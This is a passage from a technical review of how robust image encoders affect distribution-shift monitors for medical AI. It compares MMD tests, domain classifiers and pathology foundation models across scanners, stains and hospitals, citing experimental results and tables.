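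- The stronger set, with a Cramér's V of 0.396, used only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings.
- The baseline set, at 0.255, was a random sample with the natural correlations.
- The weaker set, at 0.166, had equal numbers of images from each topic within each combination.

They trained a ResNet-50 on each set with CLIP's loss. As in the earlier experiments, they measured distraction by the gaps in accuracy between the two arrangements of processing and between the two versions of the paired-camera test. Distraction was consistently higher after training on the stronger set and tended to be lower after training on the weaker one. Two other architectures gave consistent results.

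Metadata probes were less conclusive on these three sets, so the evidence that natural correlations affect image-text encoders comes mainly from the distraction scores. These scores may be more useful than the probes for monitoring because they depend on distances.

One result fits the shortcut explanation less well. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. Probes still predicted JPEG settings with 30% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. The team suggests that the generator reproduces camera and processing traces from its own training data, along with their correlations with what the images show. Another possibility is that training on uniformly compressed images doesn't teach a network to ignore differences in compression.

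Self-supervised encoders are less sensitive to metadata but not fully invariant to it. Stojnić and colleagues attribute their remaining sensitivity to the traces that two views of one photograph share, as in the earlier example of two views from one scanner.

### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies, the first of which was augmentation during training. They started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet using RandAugment, a standard mixture of image changes. Removing any one of these changes usually made the network more sensitive to metadata. Adding blur reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. Adding colour jitter, greyscale and blur together greatly reduced both.

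The second remedy adds a linear layer to an already trained encoder. The layer converts each embedding into a new one of the same length, and is trained against a classifier that predicts the image's JPEG setting. First, the classifier is trained on the converted embeddings while the layer stays fixed. Then the classifier stays fixed while the layer is trained to keep each embedding close to the original, push apart embeddings of images with the same JPEG setting, and make the classifier's prediction as uncertain as possible. These two steps alternate ten times.

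The layer reduced both probe accuracy and distraction in CLIP, SigLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and supervised networks. Although it was trained only on JPEG settings, it also reduced sensitivity to other metadata. Object recognition stayed the same or improved slightly, except in the ResNet-50 shown in the table, where it got slightly worse.

| Remedy | JPEG probe | Resizing probe | Camera-maker probe | Object recognition | JPEG distraction | Camera distraction |
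|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Extra augmentations | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.1% | — | — |

Distraction fell by a larger proportion than probe accuracy. With both remedies, JPEG distraction dropped by almost 90%, while the JPEG probe kept more than a third of its advantage over guessing. A trained classifier could therefore still recover some of the information, but that information had much less influence on which images were neighbours.

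The linear layer may have done this by shrinking some directions of the embedding, which weakens an MMD test more than it weakens a probe, as in the earlier example with 32 numbers.

### What robustness may cost a monitor

Making an encoder more robust may remove the signal that a shift test relies on. This is an inference, because neither Ramos and colleagues nor Stojnić and colleagues ran shift tests. By the earlier estimate, halving how far a new camera moves the embeddings, relative to their ordinary variation, would roughly quadruple the number of images an MMD test needs to detect the change.

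Removing information about one property may also remove information about others. In the table, a layer trained only on JPEG settings lowered accuracy at identifying the camera's maker from 23.8% to 19.4%. A hospital that used such a layer to stop false alarms about compression could also make its monitor less sensitive to a new scanner.

The closest evidence on detection concerns generated images. Stojnić and colleagues used nearest neighbours to tell real photographs from generated ones, and found that networks trained with strong JPEG correlations did better than a network trained on the original ImageNet. Sensitivity to fine pixel patterns made recognition less reliable but helped with detection. However, the detector used labelled examples of both kinds of image, and a monitor for unknown shifts has no labelled examples of the shift.

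A hospital could avoid the conflict by using a robust encoder for diagnosis and a more sensitive one for monitoring. It might also take the monitor's embedding from an earlier layer. When Stojnić and colleagues probed the five blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, accuracy at predicting metadata rose up to the third block and then declined. A monitor using the third block's output might therefore detect processing changes that are fainter in the final embedding, but it could also raise more alarms about harmless changes.

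## Do monitors built on these encoders miss changes of scanner, stain or hospital?

Monitors built on self-supervised encoders have detected most of the scanner changes tested, even though the encoders were trained on augmented images. The most direct evidence comes from X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, where SimCLR encoders gave more detection power than encoders trained with labels. Results on pathology slides are less reassuring, because a change of hospital, relative to sampling noise, affected some large self-supervised encoders less than half as much as it affected other encoders. The change was still visible in all of them.

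### X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs

Roschewitz and colleagues applied the MMD test to embeddings shortened to 32 principal components, and compared five ResNet-50 encoders:

- a network with random weights
- a network trained on ImageNet's labels
- the task model, which predicted pneumonia, breast density or diabetic retinopathy
- a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet photographs
- a SimCLR encoder trained on the same type of medical image as the test data

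They simulated acquisition shifts by changing the mix of equipment that produced the new images. Besides the PadChest X-rays, they used EMBED, a collection of American mammograms from six scanners. For retinal photographs, they combined three public collections from the United States, India and France, and varied the share of images from each. They drew new samples 200 times for every shift and counted how often each test raised an alarm.

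On EMBED, with 250 new exams, the output-based test detected 25% of acquisition shifts, while the embedding tests detected at least 80% with every encoder except the random one. Across the datasets, the embedding tests detected acquisition shifts substantially more often with SimCLR encoders than with supervised ones. The encoder trained only on ImageNet sometimes did better than the one trained on medical images, especially when the shift was subtle or the new sample was small. A hospital could therefore use an existing SimCLR encoder without training its own.

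The SimCLR encoders also did better than the supervised ones when the share of female patients changed. In one set of chest X-rays, neither supervised encoder could detect a fall from 44% to 25%, even with large samples. The SimCLR encoders detected 85% of such shifts on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The output-based test detected fewer than 5%, presumably because the pneumonia classifier's predictions hardly depend on sex.

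On the retinal data, all the self-supervised encoders outperformed the supervised ones but did not differ significantly from each other. They included RETFound, a masked autoencoder trained on a large set of retinal images, which might have been expected to do better because masked autoencoders retain more information about colour and noise than SimCLR does. The shift may have been too easy to detect for differences between these encoders to show, because the three collections differ in country, camera and image quality, and some of the images were taken with phones. RETFound also uses a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50, so the comparison does not isolate the training method.

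These experiments did not compare images of the same patients from different scanners, so the monitors may have partly detected differences between the patients each scanner served. In the X-ray and mammography tests, the reference images already came from all the scanners, so the principal components could capture differences between them. They might not capture how images from a scanner the hospital has never used differ.

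### Combining embeddings with outputs

The embedding test was much weaker at detecting prevalence shift. With 1,000 new images it detected fewer than half of these shifts on average, while the output-based test did significantly better. A hospital does not know in advance which kind of shift will occur, so Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two tests in a detector they call Duo.

Duo runs one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class on the task model's outputs and one MMD test on the embeddings, then applies the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. For a pneumonia classifier with two classes, at a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one of the three p-values must fall below about 0.017, compared with 0.05 for the embedding test alone. With 1,000 new images, Duo still detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time. The false-alarm rate stayed near 5% except on EMBED, where small random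 differences between samples triggered the output-based test somewhat too often.

After an alarm, a second procedure tries to identify the cause:

1. Estimate how common the disease is in the new images from the task model's outputs.
2. Resample the reference set to match that prevalence.
3. Repeat the embedding test. If the difference has disappeared, attribute the shift to prevalence.
4. If it remains, conclude that the images themselves have changed, and repeat the output-based test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that prevalence has changed too.

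With 500 new images, or 250 mammography exams, this procedure correctly identified an average of 89% of acquisition shifts. It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because both change the images.

An encoder that misses a shift would do more damage here than in simple detection. Suppose a new scanner changes the pneumonia classifier's outputs but not the embeddings. The outputs trigger an alarm, the embedding test in step 3 finds no difference, and the procedure wrongly attributes the shift to prevalence. The hospital might then recalibrate the classifier for a change in disease frequency that never happened. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that such a correction can drastically worsen calibration when the cause is a change in the images.

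### Why did augmentation training not blind these monitors?

There are at least three plausible explanations, none of which the experiments tested separately.

The choice of layer may affect what a monitor detects. Roschewitz and colleagues took their embeddings from the encoder's last layer, presumably before SimCLR's projection head. Chen and colleagues found that this layer retained far more information about noise than the head's output did, so a monitor using the head's output might miss scanner changes that Roschewitz and colleagues' monitors detected.

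The monitors may also have detected scanner changes because SimCLR's augmentations imitate only part of what a scanner does. Training doesn't push the encoder to discard traces of the machine that survive the augmentations and appear in both views of an X-ray. Ramos and colleagues' results with image-text encoders fit this explanation, because augmentations removed traces of software processing more reliably than traces of the camera. Nobody has established which differences between the PadChest or EMBED scanners the monitors responded to.

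The third explanation, which Roschewitz and colleagues favour, is that supervised encoders discard even more. Supervised networks usually train on augmented images too. Koch and colleagues, for example, trained their diabetic retinopathy classifier with random crops, flips, rotations and colour distortion. Stojnić and colleagues also showed, in their experiment with JPEG compression, that supervised training can make a network largely ignore an image property.

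However, Ramos and colleagues found that supervised networks often retained more information about image processing than self-supervised ones. They used probes rather than MMD tests, and many of their best supervised networks were ConvNeXts, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared only ResNet-50s. SimCLR's advantage over supervised training may therefore not extend to other architectures or to fainter shifts.

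### A weaker MMD test on retinal images

Koch and colleagues found a deep-kernel MMD test to be less reliable than a domain classifier. The kernel test trains a network to make the MMD between two sets of images as large as possible. They compared these two methods and an output-based test on 130,486 retinal photographs from hospitals in California. In one simulated shift, the reference set contained images of adequate, good and excellent quality, while the new set contained only images of adequate quality.

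The table gives the detection power for this shift when each method could train on 1,000 images from each set. The columns show the number of additional images used for the test.

| Method | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier, ResNet-50, 512 × 512 pixels | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Domain classifier, ResNet-50, 96 × 96 pixels | 23% | 45% | 66% | 98% |
| Domain classifier, four-layer network | 8% | 6% | 13% | 18% |
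| Deep-kernel MMD, 96 × 96 pixels | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |

The kernel test needed too much memory for full-sized images, but resolution explains only part of the gap, because the domain classifier was still far better at 96 × 96 pixels. The kernel test's shallow network matters more, since a domain classifier with a similar network did even worse than the kernel test. Koch and colleagues did not test MMD on embeddings from a large pretrained encoder, so these results do not show that it is a poor way to compare them.

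The kernel test was not weaker for every shift. With 500 test images, it detected a change in ethnicity every time, while the domain classifier detected it 93% of the time. When the new images were of worse quality than any in the reference set, all three methods detected the shift every time after training on 100 images from each set, though the kernel test needed about 200 test images and the others about 50.

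Only the domain classifier detected a change in patients' sex, and it needed 30,000 training images from each set to reach 79% power. Human experts cannot see a patient's sex in retinal photographs, and it is much harder to detect there than in chest X-rays. How well a monitor detects a shift therefore depends on the type of image as well as on the encoder.

### How far a change of hospital moves pathology embeddings

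Pathology has more encoders to choose from. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue, usually pink and purple with haematoxylin and eosin, and scan them into very large images. Software cuts these into small tiles, and an encoder turns each tile into an embedding. The colours depend on the laboratory's chemicals and procedure, so images from a new hospital can differ in stain colour as well as in scanner.

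Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *HistoFID*, compared six encoders on breast tissue. They measured shifts with the Fréchet distance, which treats each set of embeddings as a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_X+\Sigma_Y-2(\Sigma_X\Sigma_Y)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance depends on the scale of the embeddings, so raw values can't be compared across encoders. Two halves of the same collection, with 25,000 tiles each, gave distances from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the encoder. Bhat and colleagues call the distance between these halves the encoder's floor and divide the encoder's other distances by it. The table shows these ratios for a change of collection, from their own archive to public slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), and for an artificial change of stain applied to the same tiles.

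| Encoder | Training | Floor | Change of collection | Change of stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | image-text | 14.7 | 17.4 | 3.74 |
| Phikon-v2 | DINOv2 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 3.72 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet labels | 8.5 | 16.3 | 3.34 |
| UNI2-h | DINOv2 | 35.9 | 7.8 | 2.56 |
| Virchow2 | DINOv2 | 175.2 | 7.6 | 2.56 |
| Prov-GigaPath | DINOv2 | 123.7 | 7.3 | 2.32 |

Bhat and colleagues call the first three encoders sensitive and the last three invariant, and recommend a sensitive one for detecting changes of scanner, stain or hospital. The training method alone does not explain the difference, since DINOv2 encoders appear in both groups. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the scale of the features, the breadth of the training data and the strength of the augmentations all contribute.

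Every encoder gave a distance well above its floor, so a ratio of 7 does not show that a monitor would miss the shift. Whether a test raises an alarm depends on how much the floor varies by chance. If repeated random splits of one collection gave distances within 5% of each other, ratios of 7 and 17 would both be easy to detect. *HistoFID* compares distances, not tests with a fixed false-alarm rate, so it does not measure detection power.

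The ratio also depends on the number of tiles. Bhat and colleagues note that with $N$ tiles per side, the estimated distance exceeds the true distance $\mathrm{FD}_\infty$ by about $c/N$, where $c$ depends on the encoder. If the floor consists only of this sampling error, and $c$ is similar for both comparisons, then

$$\text{ratio}\approx\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\infty+c/N}{c/N}=1+\frac{N\,\mathrm{FD}_\infty}{c}.$$

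With a tenth as many tiles, Prov-GigaPath's ratio would fall from 7.3 to about 1.6 and CONCH's from 17.4 to about 2.6. A low ratio can mean either that the shift moves the embeddings only slightly or that the encoder has a large $c$, so the ratio does not directly measure invariance. The difference between encoders would matter most for a small hospital or a subtle shift.

The change of collection was large, because the archive included slides with special stains for individual proteins as well as standard ones, and the tissue differed too. Correcting the colours with standard software barely reduced the distance and sometimes increased it. The artificial stain change is a cleaner comparison because the tissue is identical, and the encoders differed less on it, with ratios from 2.32 to 3.74.

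### Reading the perturbation table

Bhat and colleagues also altered 1,000 tiles in 25 ways and measured the Fréchet distance between the original and altered tiles. For each encoder, they rescaled the distances so that the smallest was 0 and the largest was 1. The table shows six of the 25 alterations.

| Encoder | Salt-and-pepper noise | Strong JPEG compression | Blur | Rotation by 90° | Hue shift | Horizontal flip |
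|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Phikon-v2 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| UNI2-h | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Virchow2 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The scores can be compared between alterations in a row but not between encoders in a column. Suppose a hue shift produces a distance of 10 in one encoder and 1 in another, while noise, the largest effect, produces 1,000 and 100, and the smallest effect is zero in both. Both encoders score 0.01 for hue, although the distances differ tenfold. A score of 0 does not establish invariance, because each encoder's smallest effect scores 0 whatever its size. *HistoFID* warns against absolute comparisons between encoders in its methods section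 but calls the values comparable in its results section.

Within each row, hue has a much smaller effect than noise or compression. For the four DINOv2 encoders, blur also has a small effect compared with JPEG compression. A monitor using one of these encoders might therefore need more tiles to detect a slightly out-of-focus scanner than a new compression setting, depending on the strength of each change. Bhat and colleagues write that noise had the largest effect on every encoder, but in their table compression affected Prov-GigaPath more.

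Three of the paper's eight authors work at Turocrates.ai, whose proprietary image codec, TuroCompress, performed best among the codecs tested. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the codec results, but it has no obvious bearing on which encoders respond most to a change of hospital.

### Scanner and hospital signatures

Other studies confirm that the origin of a slide can be predicted accurately from pathology embeddings. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten pathology encoders on 2,000 tiles from 200 TCGA slides, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For every encoder, a linear probe identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy, compared with 25% for always guessing the most common centre. Accuracy for cancer type was lower, at 69–83%.

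The trace also affected distances between embeddings, which matter more for an MMD test. For all of the ten encoders except Virchow2, a tile's 50 nearest neighbours came more often from the same centre than from the same type of cancer.

De Jong and colleagues also tested SRA MoCo v3, a small contrastive encoder designed for robustness. The probe identified the centre in only 69% of cases, but it also identified the cancer type in only 49%. The encoder was trained on a small dataset with a single type of tissue, so it may retain less information of every kind.

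Hospitals differ in their patients, tissue preparation and stains as well as their scanners, so embeddings may differ between hospitals even when the scanner is the same. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) includes data from five Dutch hospitals, three of which used the same model of scanner while the other two each used a different one. In a plot of the two main directions of Phikon-v2's embeddings, the three hospitals with the same scanner formed a single cloud and the other two formed their own. A monitor built on this encoder might therefore detect a new scanner easily but have more difficulty detecting a change between hospitals that use the same one.

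Scanning the same tissue on several machines separates the scanner's effect from the patients' more directly. Two studies that did this, *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) and *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), found that pathology encoders remain sensitive to the scanner. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found a similar problem with blood cells, where probes could identify the scanner almost perfectly from the embeddings.

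Filiot and colleagues plotted embeddings of the same tissue from seven scanners, using the encoder H-Optimus-0. The embeddings from each scanner formed a cloud of similar shape but in a different position, as if each scanner had added a roughly constant offset. A constant offset makes the scanner change easier for an MMD test to detect, because the tiles all move in the same direction and their movements do not cancel out.

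But the offset cannot be the whole effect. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) trained a correction on tissue scanned by different machines, using other regions of the same slide to predict how the scanner had shifted each embedding. The correction reduced the average distance between embeddings of the same tissue from different scanners by only 16.3–38.5%. Much of the shift therefore seems to vary between pieces of tissue in ways that are hard to predict, and some of it may cancel out in an average.

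### Conflicting measures of sensitivity

PathoROB, a benchmark introduced by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, measures how strongly hospitals influence an encoder's distances. For each tile, it counts two kinds of near neighbour: those with the same biological class from another hospital ($SO$) and those with another class from the same hospital ($OS$). The robustness index is

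$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}.$$

An index of 1 means biology always outweighs the hospital among these neighbours, and 0 means the reverse. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, Kömen and colleagues obtained scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 encoders, and encoders trained on more data tended to score higher.

Filiot and colleagues measured a robustness index for four of the encoders in *HistoFID*, and de Jong and colleagues reported a probe accuracy for the same four.

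| Encoder | *HistoFID* ratio, change of collection | Robustness index | Medical centre identified by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 16.6 | 0.47 | 99.3% |
| UNI2-h | 7.8 | 0.76 | 96.0% |
| Virchow2 | 7.6 | 0.86 | 95.7% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 7.3 | 0.62 | 93.4% |

Phikon-v2 is the most sensitive of the four encoders on all three measures. The measures conflict for Prov-GigaPath, which has the lowest *HistoFID* ratio but the second-lowest robustness index. Its index on the Dutch hospitals was 0.38, meaning that most of the neighbours counted shared the tile's hospital but not its class, so it would be misleading to call this encoder invariant. An encoder that represents biology weakly can score low on both measures, because the robustness index compares the hospital's influence with that of biology, whereas *HistoFID* compares a shift with sampling error.

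### Encoders trained to ignore the scanner

Developers of pathology encoders regard these signatures as a defect and have begun to remove them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, which adjusts existing encoders using matching tiles from tissue that a laboratory stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines.

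In each training step, SPECTRA selects 900 tissue locations and two combinations of scanner and stain. Given a tile from the first combination, the encoder must find the tile from the same location among the 900 from the second. All 900 candidates have the same scanner and stain, so recognising these does not help the encoder find the match, although it can in ordinary SimCLR training.

The developers excluded two scanners and three stains from training to see whether the effect would generalise. They then measured how often a tile's nearest neighbour, among 256 candidates from a different scanner, was its true match. After the adjustment, this rate rose from 75–98% to more than 99% for all seven encoders. Across stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The robustness index of Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.84.

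SPECTRA discards its projection heads after training, as SimCLR does, yet the embeddings from the layer before the heads still changed substantially. Using that layer may therefore keep a monitor from missing a shift only when the training pairs do not differ in the property the monitor needs to detect.

Filiot and colleagues adjusted ten encoders with their own method and obtained similar results. Before the adjustment, automatic clustering of Phikon-v2's embeddings partly reproduced the division between the five Dutch hospitals, with an agreement score of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Afterwards the score fell to 0.01, although none of the five hospitals had contributed training images. The clusters now matched the presence of cancer instead, with a score of 0.67.

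Neither study ran a shift test, and a monitor may still detect a new scanner from a robust encoder's embeddings. If a scanner moved every embedding by the same small amount, each tile could remain closest to its true match while the two scanners' embeddings were easy to tell apart. For example, before any adjustment, H-Optimus-0 found the right tile across scanners 97.8% of the time, yet Filiot and colleagues' plots show clear offsets between scanners. But if the adjustment also shrinks those offsets relative to ordinary variation, a monitor would need more images to detect them.

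Other developers are pursuing the same goal. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) uses strong augmentations to reduce the traces of individual datasets, and *HERO* (2026) presents a new encoder with the highest robustness index on PathoROB. If a hospital switches its monitor to one of these encoders, the monitor could become less sensitive to scanner changes without the hospital noticing.

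Taking embeddings from an earlier layer may restore some sensitivity to the scanner. In the original H-Optimus-0, the ability to match tissue across scanners develops mainly in the last few blocks, so earlier blocks should respond more strongly to the scanner. After Filiot and colleagues' adjustment, the network reached the same matching accuracy about eight blocks earlier, so a monitor would have to use a considerably earlier layer.

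## Have shifts that embeddings hide been shown to harm task models?

No published study appears to show that an encoder's invariance hid a shift from a monitor while the same shift made a task model worse. Separate studies have found monitors that barely respond to some image changes, and classifiers that fail badly on images from new equipment. But where researchers measured such classifier failures, the new equipment had also changed the embeddings, so a monitor would probably have detected the shift.

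### What a demonstration would need

In the hospital example, the pneumonia classifier and the monitor's encoder are separate networks. To show that the encoder hid a harmful scanner change, an experiment would have to establish three things:

1. The monitor stays silent. With the number of images a hospital would realistically use, it raises alarms hardly more often than its false-alarm rate.
2. The task model gets worse. Judged against confirmed diagnoses, it makes more errors on images from the new scanner.
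3. The encoder's invariance is the cause. The same test detects the shift when it uses an encoder that lacks the invariance.

Without a comparison between encoders, the monitor's failure to detect the shift could have another explanation, such as too few images or a principal component analysis that discarded the relevant direction. The cleanest comparison would use two encoders trained identically except for their augmentations, like the CLIP-style models that Ramos and colleagues trained. The earlier experiments on X-rays and mammograms do not meet this standard, because monitors using SimCLR encoders detected most of the scanner changes.

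Detectors that use the classifier's own features, rather than a separate encoder's, have a similar problem when different inputs get the same features. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) notes that sharing features in this way can improve the classifier's accuracy, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes it as one of two basic ways such detectors fail.

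### Visible or hidden, harmful or harmless

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) found a harmful shift and a harmless one in the same experiment. It used PathGen-CLIP, an image-text encoder trained on 1.6 million captioned pathology images, to classify tissue tiles as tumour or normal. The reference tiles came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and the new tiles came from two hospitals that each used a different type.

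The embeddings from both new hospitals were far from the reference. For batches of 5,000 tiles, the MMD was about 25 times as large as for batches from the reference hospitals. Guan and Zhou measured the classifier's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a random tumour tile a higher score than a random normal tile. The AUC fell by about 0.25 at the hospital with a Hamamatsu scanner but rose slightly at the one with a Philips scanner. By Mahalanobis distance, another measure of shift, the Philips tiles were about twice as far from the reference as the Hamamatsu tiles, even though the classifier did worse only on the Hamamatsu tiles.

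The classifier's average confidence was a better guide. It fell in all 20 batches from the Hamamatsu hospital and rose in all 20 from the Philips hospital, but batches from one hospital share a scanner and a staining procedure, so this amounts to two independent cases. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that unusual image artefacts do not consistently make a model less confident. But it also found that confidence-based detectors were better than feature-based ones at identifying wrong predictions, though worse at identifying unusual images.

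Detectable but harmless shifts also occur outside imaging. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes four tabular datasets on which MMD and other detectors readily identified shifts that did not materially reduce accuracy. The paper's alternative detector briefly retrains part of the model to change its predictions on the new data while still predicting labelled reference cases correctly, and raises an alarm if this is unusually easy. Its signal depended more on the loss of accuracy than on the size of the shift.

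A shift that is both hidden and harmless is easy to construct. For example, if preprocessing removes a uniform change in brightness before an X-ray reaches the monitor or the classifier, neither is affected. In one set of real chest X-rays, supervised encoders missed a fall in the share of female patients. That shift was probably harmless, because the pneumonia classifier's predictions barely changed.

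| | Task model gets worse | Task model does not get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings reveal the shift | Tissue tiles from the Hamamatsu scanner | Tissue tiles from the Philips scanner |
| Embeddings hide the shift | No full demonstration | Brightness change removed by preprocessing |

### When the monitor and the classifier share an encoder

In Guan and Zhou's experiment, the monitor and the classifier used the same embeddings. This arrangement rules out one kind of hidden harm. Let $f$ be the frozen encoder, $c$ a classifier that receives only its embeddings, and $t$ the effect of the new scanner. If $f(t(x))=f(x)$ for every image, then

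$$c(f(t(x)))=c(f(x)),$$

so every patient gets the same prediction as before. The encoder hides the scanner change from the monitor, but it also protects the classifier from it.

A harmful scanner change can therefore stay hidden only if this arrangement does not fully hold. The task model may be a separate network that responds to contrast or sharpness, as in the hospital example. It may be a copy of the monitor's encoder that became sensitive to those properties again when developers fine-tuned it on diagnoses. Or the embeddings may move slightly in a direction that the classifier weights heavily.

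If a shift moves each embedding by at most $\varepsilon$, the score of a linear classifier with weights $w$ changes by at most $\lVert w\rVert\varepsilon$. The MMD between the original and shifted embeddings is at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, regardless of the weights. A shift with a small MMD can therefore still change the diagnosis when the classifier's weights are large.

In the earlier example with an embedding of 32 numbers, a classifier could respond strongly to a contrast change that the MMD test needed thousands of images to detect. It might learn this response if the sickest patients in its training data were X-rayed on a machine with higher contrast. A new scanner that raised contrast for everyone would then cause the classifier to rate healthy patients as sicker than they are.

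The protection also requires each image's embedding to stay the same, but a monitor checks only the distribution of embeddings. Suppose the embedding is a single number, positive for sick patients and negative for healthy ones, with equal numbers of each and a distribution symmetric about zero. If a new scanner reversed the sign of every embedding, the distribution would not change, but every diagnosis would be wrong. This shift is unlikely, but the encoder would be highly sensitive to it despite the unchanged distribution. An experiment therefore has to compare embeddings of the same patient or tissue before and after the change to establish invariance.

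Even exact invariance does not protect a task model when the correct answer changes along with the image. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. In many pairs, the two images differed in obvious ways, such as the direction an animal faced. The researchers wrote a simple question for each image in 150 pairs and gave them to AI models that can interpret images, several of which used CLIP as their encoder.

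People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the models answered both questions in a pair correctly less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers selected these pairs because CLIP represented them poorly, so the result does not measure how often a real shift would cause such errors.

### Changes that no input test can detect

A task model can also get worse without any change in the images. Suppose the hospital's radiologists begin to diagnose pneumonia from faint shadows that they used to consider normal. The same kinds of X-ray arrive and the classifier gives the same answers, but more of those answers now count as wrong. Here $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed while $P(X)$ has not.

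If the relationship between images and diagnoses changes but the distribution of images doesn't, no test can detect the shift without diagnoses, because the distributions of pixels, embeddings and the classifier's predictions all stay the same. A change in disease prevalence usually alters the distribution of images too, so a test without diagnoses may still detect it.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives an example with tabular data. The simulation gradually weakened the link between the variables recording interference with work and treatment. At all 20 steps, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each variable separately gave p-values well above 0.05. Such tests would miss some changes that a joint test could detect.

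If a monitor that tests embeddings detects no shift but the classifier gets worse, an experimenter could conclude that the encoder hid a shift when in fact the relation between images and labels changed. Testing the pixels as well can help to distinguish the two cases. With enough images, a pixel test can detect a scanner change that the encoder hides, but it can never detect a new definition of pneumonia, because that changes the labels and not the images.

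### Blood cells from four datasets

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence of harm. They tested 15 frozen encoders, some trained on blood cells or tissue and others on general images. For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier to recognise five types of white blood cell in one public dataset, then tested it on three datasets of images taken with other equipment.

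They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives each cell type a score that penalises both missed cells and false identifications, then averages those scores. On unseen images from the original dataset, the encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect. On the other datasets, macro-F1 fell by 34–72%.

The classifiers also became overconfident. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.004 to 0.35. Recalibrating them on images from the original dataset reduced the error only to 0.32. Confidence did fall at the Hamamatsu hospital in Guan and Zhou's study, but a monitor that relies on such a drop might respond too weakly to this kind of failure.

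The most accurate encoder on the original dataset was not the most robust. DinoBloom-L, which was trained on blood cells, came first on that dataset but tenth of 15 on MLL23, a dataset from a Metafer scanner. With DinoBloom-B, a smaller version, the classifier labelled only 16% of the lymphocytes in MLL23 correctly and mislabelled 57% as neutrophils. With DINOv2-B, it labelled 82% of the lymphocytes correctly.

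Sharma and Tapadiva report that DinoBloom was invariant to synthetic stain changes but failed on the real scanner. An encoder can therefore pass a test with simulated colour changes and still respond badly to new equipment. They also identified MLL23 as part of DinoBloom's training data, so unfamiliarity with that dataset does not explain the failure.

This shift was visible in the embeddings. For 11 of the encoders, Sharma and Tapadiva trained linear probes to identify which of the four datasets an image came from, using the same mix of cell types from each dataset. The probes were right for 99–100% of images, compared with 25% for guessing, and were almost as accurate when all the images showed one type of cell. The largest measurable effect of the shift was a change in each feature's mean, which an MMD test can usually detect if it is large enough. The study did not include a monitor,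 but its results suggest that a visible shift caused the harm.

The accuracy of these probes did not predict which encoders lost the most performance (correlation of about −0.09). This is unsurprising because the probes were almost perfect for every encoder, so their accuracy varied little.

Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three directions along which the datasets' average embeddings differed most, then retrained the classifiers. Macro-F1 rose by 0.063 on average on the other datasets and did not fall on the original one. The gain was 0.145 for DINOv2-S but only 0.01–0.05 for the DinoBloom encoders. The classifiers had apparently relied partly on traces of the equipment, but removing those traces recovered only a small part of the performance lost on the other datasets.

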